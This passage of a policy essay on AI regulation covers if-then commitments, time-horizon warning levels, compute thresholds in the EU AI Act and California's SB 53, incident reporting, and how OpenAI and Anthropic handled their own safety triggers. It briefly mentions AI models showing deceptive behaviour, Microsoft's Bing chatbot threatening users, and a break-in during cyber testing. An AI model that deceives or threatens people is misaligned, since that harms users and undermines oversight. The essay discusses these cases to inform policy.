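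The Institute is the government body that tests advanced models. The clause gives no date, but it can't work until someone has built and timed intrusions that take a skilled human a full working week. METR's measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, so a minister who used its current tasks could wait indefinitely for a reliable 40-hour result.

### How early should the warning come?

The 14-hour warning gives developers time to build safeguards before their models reach 40 hours. If this takes *m* months and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, the warning level should be

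warning level = danger level × 2^(−*m*/*d*)

If the work takes six months and the capability doubles every four months, the warning level is 40/2^1.5, or about 14 hours. If the capability doubles every seven months, the warning level is about 22 hours. An if-then rule therefore needs an estimate of how fast the capability is growing, but not a forecast of when the danger will arrive.

An error in that estimate matters less than an error in a date. If lawmakers choose 14 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, developers get ten and a half months instead of six, so they start some work early. But if they choose 22 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, developers get less than three and a half months. Lawmakers who can't settle the rate should therefore use the fastest plausible one. Even this may not be enough, because progress comes in jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 had more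 than twice the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, and another jump of that size would take a model most of the way from 14 hours to 40.

Agreeing on a trigger in advance should also make it harder to explain away later. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines commitments people might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if a model showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all these conditions, so companies should pause. The post rightly warns that people get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them. But nobody agreed to these conditions in 2020, and someone choosing them afterwards can pick ones that have already come true. "What looks like deceptive behaviour" would also be a poor trigger, since a single odd answer might satisfy it.

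Karnofsky acknowledges that if-then commitments don't suit every risk. They work best where prevention is possible and one event could do great harm. When damage builds up through many small incidents, there may be no obvious moment for a rule to take effect, and governments may do better to monitor the damage and respond.

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

The specimen clause doesn't specify which models the Institute should test, and testing every new model would overwhelm it. Lawmakers have looked for an easy way to pick out the models that deserve attention, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

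| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Notify the government, report on the security of the weights, share the results of safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
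| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information and report serious incidents | In force |

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over five weeks and 10²⁶ in about a year.

Heim and Koessler explain why a regulator can work with a threshold based on training compute. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, so the developer knows early whether the law will apply. The company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Compute also roughly tracks cost, so most small companies and universities stay below the threshold. By contrast, nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until after its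 release.

Training compute is an indirect proxy for the risk that concerns legislators. More compute usually makes a model better at prediction, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. Each step has exceptions. Heim and Koessler note that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They therefore recommend using compute only to decide which models to examine, and testing those models to decide which safeguards to require.

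The EU's law follows much of this advice. Under the official text of *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. But *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that the number will matter more than "presumed" suggests, because it is the only clear cutoff in the law. A company can check its model against the number before there is agreement on what counts as a high-impact capability.

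### How a threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that first needed *C*₀ operations needs *C*₀/*g*^*t* after *t* years. At a threefold improvement a year, a requirement of 10²⁶ operations falls to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. About five weeks later, a developer could reach the same capability without crossing even the EU's lower threshold.

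The largest training runs are also growing, by about fourfold a year according to Heim and Koessler, so lawmakers might be wrong to conclude that thresholds should fall. The table applies both rates to a threshold of 10²⁵.

| Years after the law is written | Threshold that still catches the same capability | Threshold that still catches only the largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
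| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

After three years the two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. A lawmaker who fears a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, should lower the threshold, while one who wants a small regulator to concentrate on the most advanced models should raise it. The law therefore needs to state the threshold's purpose, because otherwise no one can tell which direction counts as keeping it up to date.

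A fixed compute threshold will cover many more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10²⁵ operations by April 2025, and two had passed 10²⁶. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10²⁵, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 above 10²⁶. These forecasts extrapolate a trend, so they have the same weaknesses as any other projection.

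The threshold also excludes computing power that a model uses after training. Developers can now get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026) suggests that a capability which would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses enough computing power when answering. He finds that the EU Act, the revoked US order and the UK's emerging approach impose no duties based on computing power used this way.

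Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern models in use, such as monitoring requests or checking which model a company is really running. Major providers already sell or use the technology behind 15 of them. But he judges that none would work adequately against a capable state that ran the model itself, and the methods that depend on a cloud provider become much less effective once people can run a model on their own computers.

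EU lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated and told the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with progress. The Commission has been slow to use this power. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments wanted an update, that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. The threshold in the official text was still 10²⁵ in late July.

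A statute can also become outdated before it takes effect. During 18 months of drafting and negotiation, a capability grows about 23-fold if it doubles every four months, and about sixfold if it doubles every seven. Suppose lawmakers draft a rule for models with a time horizon above ten hours when the best model's horizon is one hour. By the time the rule takes effect, the best model's horizon is 23 hours at the faster rate, so the rule applies at once, or six hours at the slower rate, so it covers no models yet. Both outcomes are acceptable if the danger starts at ten hours, and are a problem only if lawmakers chose that threshold to single out next year's leading models.

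### Rules that produce evidence

Officials can't adjust a threshold well if companies hold most of the information. The California report treats this as a reason for laws that produce evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on advanced models that used training cost as its threshold. The report takes no position on particular bills.

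Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. They also discuss the tobacco industry, where companies suppressed research on their own products and left the public and state governments to act without it.

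Their first recommendation is disclosure. In a 2024 index of how much leading developers published, the average score was 34% for training data, 31% for steps to reduce risk and 15% for effects on society. They want developers to reveal more about their safety practices, security and tests before release, including how much time and access outside testers had. They also want legal protection for employees who report dangers.

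The second is access for independent researchers. Many companies' terms of service forbid safety research, so a researcher who demonstrates a flaw can lose their account or face legal action. Bommasani and colleagues favour a "safe harbour" that would protect good-faith research, as some rules already protect people who test computer security.

The third is incident reporting. Developers would have to report certain harmful events, and users could report them voluntarily. Officials would pass each report to the agency responsible for the subject. Regulators would then learn about dangers that no one had thought to list in a law. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow definition, because too many trivial reports can hide the important ones. They also warn that people fail to report many events even when the law requires it, as has happened with vaccine side effects.

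California adopted part of this programme within months. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all developers above its compute threshold to report critical safety incidents to the state. It protects employee whistleblowers but gives outside researchers no safe harbour. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. The EU already required incident reports, and in August 2026 the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures. By October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Such a request doesn't imply that a company has broken the law.

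Even an official who thinks powerful AI is decades away may want to know whether today's models are causing accidents. But reporting accidents doesn't prevent them, and reports no one reads may only give the impression of oversight. The California report admits both problems and recommends deciding in advance how officials will use the information.

### How much evidence should a rule require?

Given the evidence dilemma, some people want regulators to wait. Before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues wrote to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object to basing costly restrictions on extinction estimates.

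*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and argues that requiring a high standard of proof can prevent the necessary evidence from ever being produced. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Lawyers even advise firms not to put dangers in writing where a court might later read about them. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and records of past accidents cannot reveal a disaster that has not happened before.

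Casper and colleagues add that demands for more evidence have served industries before. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and a scientist who made a similar case against acting on climate change in 1990. They place these quotations beside the Lofgren letter and invite readers to guess which is which. The comparison shows that such language can delay necessary laws, but not that it is wrong about AI, since people have also used it against bad laws.

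Casper and colleagues make a similar point about *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article which argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments make major policy commitments. They note that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations that the article did not list. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the article's argument. Rishi Bommasani, the article's first author, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends many of the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want.

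Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a rule of the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models. For a rule of the second kind, such as a requirement to register a model or report an accident, they think thin evidence is a reason to act, because the rule will produce the missing evidence. They list 15 measures of this second kind. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States had only a government AI institute.

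The same distinction applies to compute thresholds. If an outdated threshold only makes a company fill in a form, the company bears a cost that Casper and colleagues call practically negligible. If the threshold determines whether a company may release a product, an outdated one could cost the company a lot of money or endanger everyone else.

They are less convincing when they extend this argument to all 15 measures. An independent risk assessment costs far more than a registration form. Another measure would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, which could change who pays for an accident. They answer the fear that reporting will lead to stricter rules by arguing that voters should be free to act on what they learn. This reply is good in principle, but a company may still worry about how officials will use its reports.

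Critics of speculative rules can also point to the EU's threshold. Lawmakers chose a number in 2023 and required the Commission to update it, yet it stayed the same while the technology changed. A law based on a guess may stay in force after the guess is out of date. This supports rules that expire or must be reviewed by a fixed date, since the duty to update the number has not been enough.

### What companies did with their own triggers

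Companies adopted if-then commitments before legislatures did, so their record in 2026 is the best available test of the idea. Under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities by level, OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February. In August it said it could not rule out the top level, "Critical", for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified Astra as its first Critical model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. A version for wider use, which refuses advanced cyber requests, began reaching customers two days later.

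This worked much as Karnofsky had hoped. The company observed a capability, or at least could not rule it out, and took a measure it had prepared, without needing a settled forecast of when such a model would appear. A legislature that started writing a rule after the first warning would have had only the seven months between "High" and "Critical" to finish it.

However, OpenAI set the levels, judged whether its model had reached them, and decided which safeguards were enough. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI's 2024 framework required a model to score "high" or below with safeguards in place for further development, and "medium" or below for release. Releasing a restricted Astra may not have conflicted even with that version, because safeguards can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also revised the framework since then. But customers and officials largely had to trust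 OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards worked.

Limiting release also does nothing about accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The specimen clause has the same gap, so its 14-hour stage should also require developers to run further tests on computers that can't reach the internet.

A company that promises to pause can later withdraw the promise. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development or release whenever its safeguards fell short of what a model required. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 dropped this pledge and relies instead on safety plans and published risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

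Karnofsky foresaw the problem and suggested that early commitments include an "escape clause", which would free a company from its commitment if a rival without one was close to building a more capable model. This is understandable for a single firm, because a pause might only let a less careful rival take the lead. But several companies' models often perform about equally well, so a company that pauses only when it is well ahead may seldom have to pause. If its rivals reason the same way, none of them will pause, even if all would prefer to do so together.

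A written pledge to pause is a poor guide to what a company will do. Anthropic dropped its pledge but still limited the release of Mythos a few weeks later. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that guidance under the EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, suggests this kind of staged access, so the decision may owe something to the law as well as to the company's own caution.

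### Who should decide?

Citing an earlier AI law in New York, Bommasani and colleagues warn that if companies alone determine whether a law covers them, many may never show any sign of complying. Outsiders need to be able to check the trigger as well as the safeguards. Amodei's September call for a slowdown also asked for outside evaluators and for relief from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, pointed out that Europe had already written much of this into law.

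Since August 2 the European Commission has had the powers that the specimen clause gives to the Institute, and more. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict access to the European market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company can't remove these powers by revising its own policy. It may still know far more about its model than the officials who judge it, and it can pay specialists much more than the Commission can.

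The Commission's evaluation unit started with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 165 models pass 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028 and all fall under the Act, a unit of that size would have four or five models per staff member. Some of those models will be exempt or belong to the same family, which would reduce the workload. Raising the threshold would reduce it further, but might exclude an efficient model with capabilities that only the largest models had in 2023.
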